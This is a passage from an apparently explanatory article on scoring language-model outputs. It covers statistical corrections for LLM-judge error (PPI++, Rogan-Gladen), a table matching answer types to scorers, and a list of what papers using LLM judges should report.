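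An alternative, PPI++, was more stable. It starts with the accuracy that human labels give on a sample, then adjusts that figure by the difference between the judge's scores on the whole test and on the sample. It gives the judge less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ put Gemma ahead in biology, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

The two methods need different samples. The Rogan–Gladen correction works with a sample stratified by correctness, because it uses only the judge's error rates. Standard PPI++ needs a random sample of each system's answers, because it uses the sample's accuracy to estimate the system's. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of this method becomes biased when accuracy differs between the sample and the test set. A practical compromise is to label a random sample from each system first, then label more answers from the rare groups and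 exclude these additions from the PPI++ estimate.

If response length affects the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and then combining the results. Fiedler recommends checking J for every system before trusting any correction, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs between systems.

### A decision table and what to report

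| Answers to grade | Scorer | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, category labels or a fixed refusal phrase | Exact match | Count outputs in the wrong format separately |
| Short spans in one style, all answerable | Token F1 | Short gold answers and the same prompt for every system |
| Successive versions of one system | Token F1 or BLEU | Read the responses when the score changes |
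| Very many short facts in free wording | Small matcher or decision model | Give it the question and test it on paraphrases and refusals |
| Short facts with possible abstentions | LLM judge with a gold answer and three labels | Mark unanswerable questions in the gold field |
| Long explanations | Checklist judge | Check that correct answers pass as well as that flawed ones fail |
| Claims with citations | Support judge with the source text | Score correctness separately |
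| A close comparison with a weak judge | People | Grade a random sample from each system |

A paper that uses an LLM judge should report:

- the judge's exact model version, its full prompt and how the program handled invalid verdicts
- the prompt for the answering model, including any length limit
- the counts of correct, wrong and abstained responses, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions
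- how many responses people labelled, how the researchers chose them and how often the labellers agreed
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals, and the judge's results on abstentions and on short and long responses
- the raw score and the corrected score, with the correction method and an interval that includes uncertainty from the human labels
- the results on adversarial items and the share of verdicts that changed between runs
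- the responses and verdicts themselves, so that others can score them again
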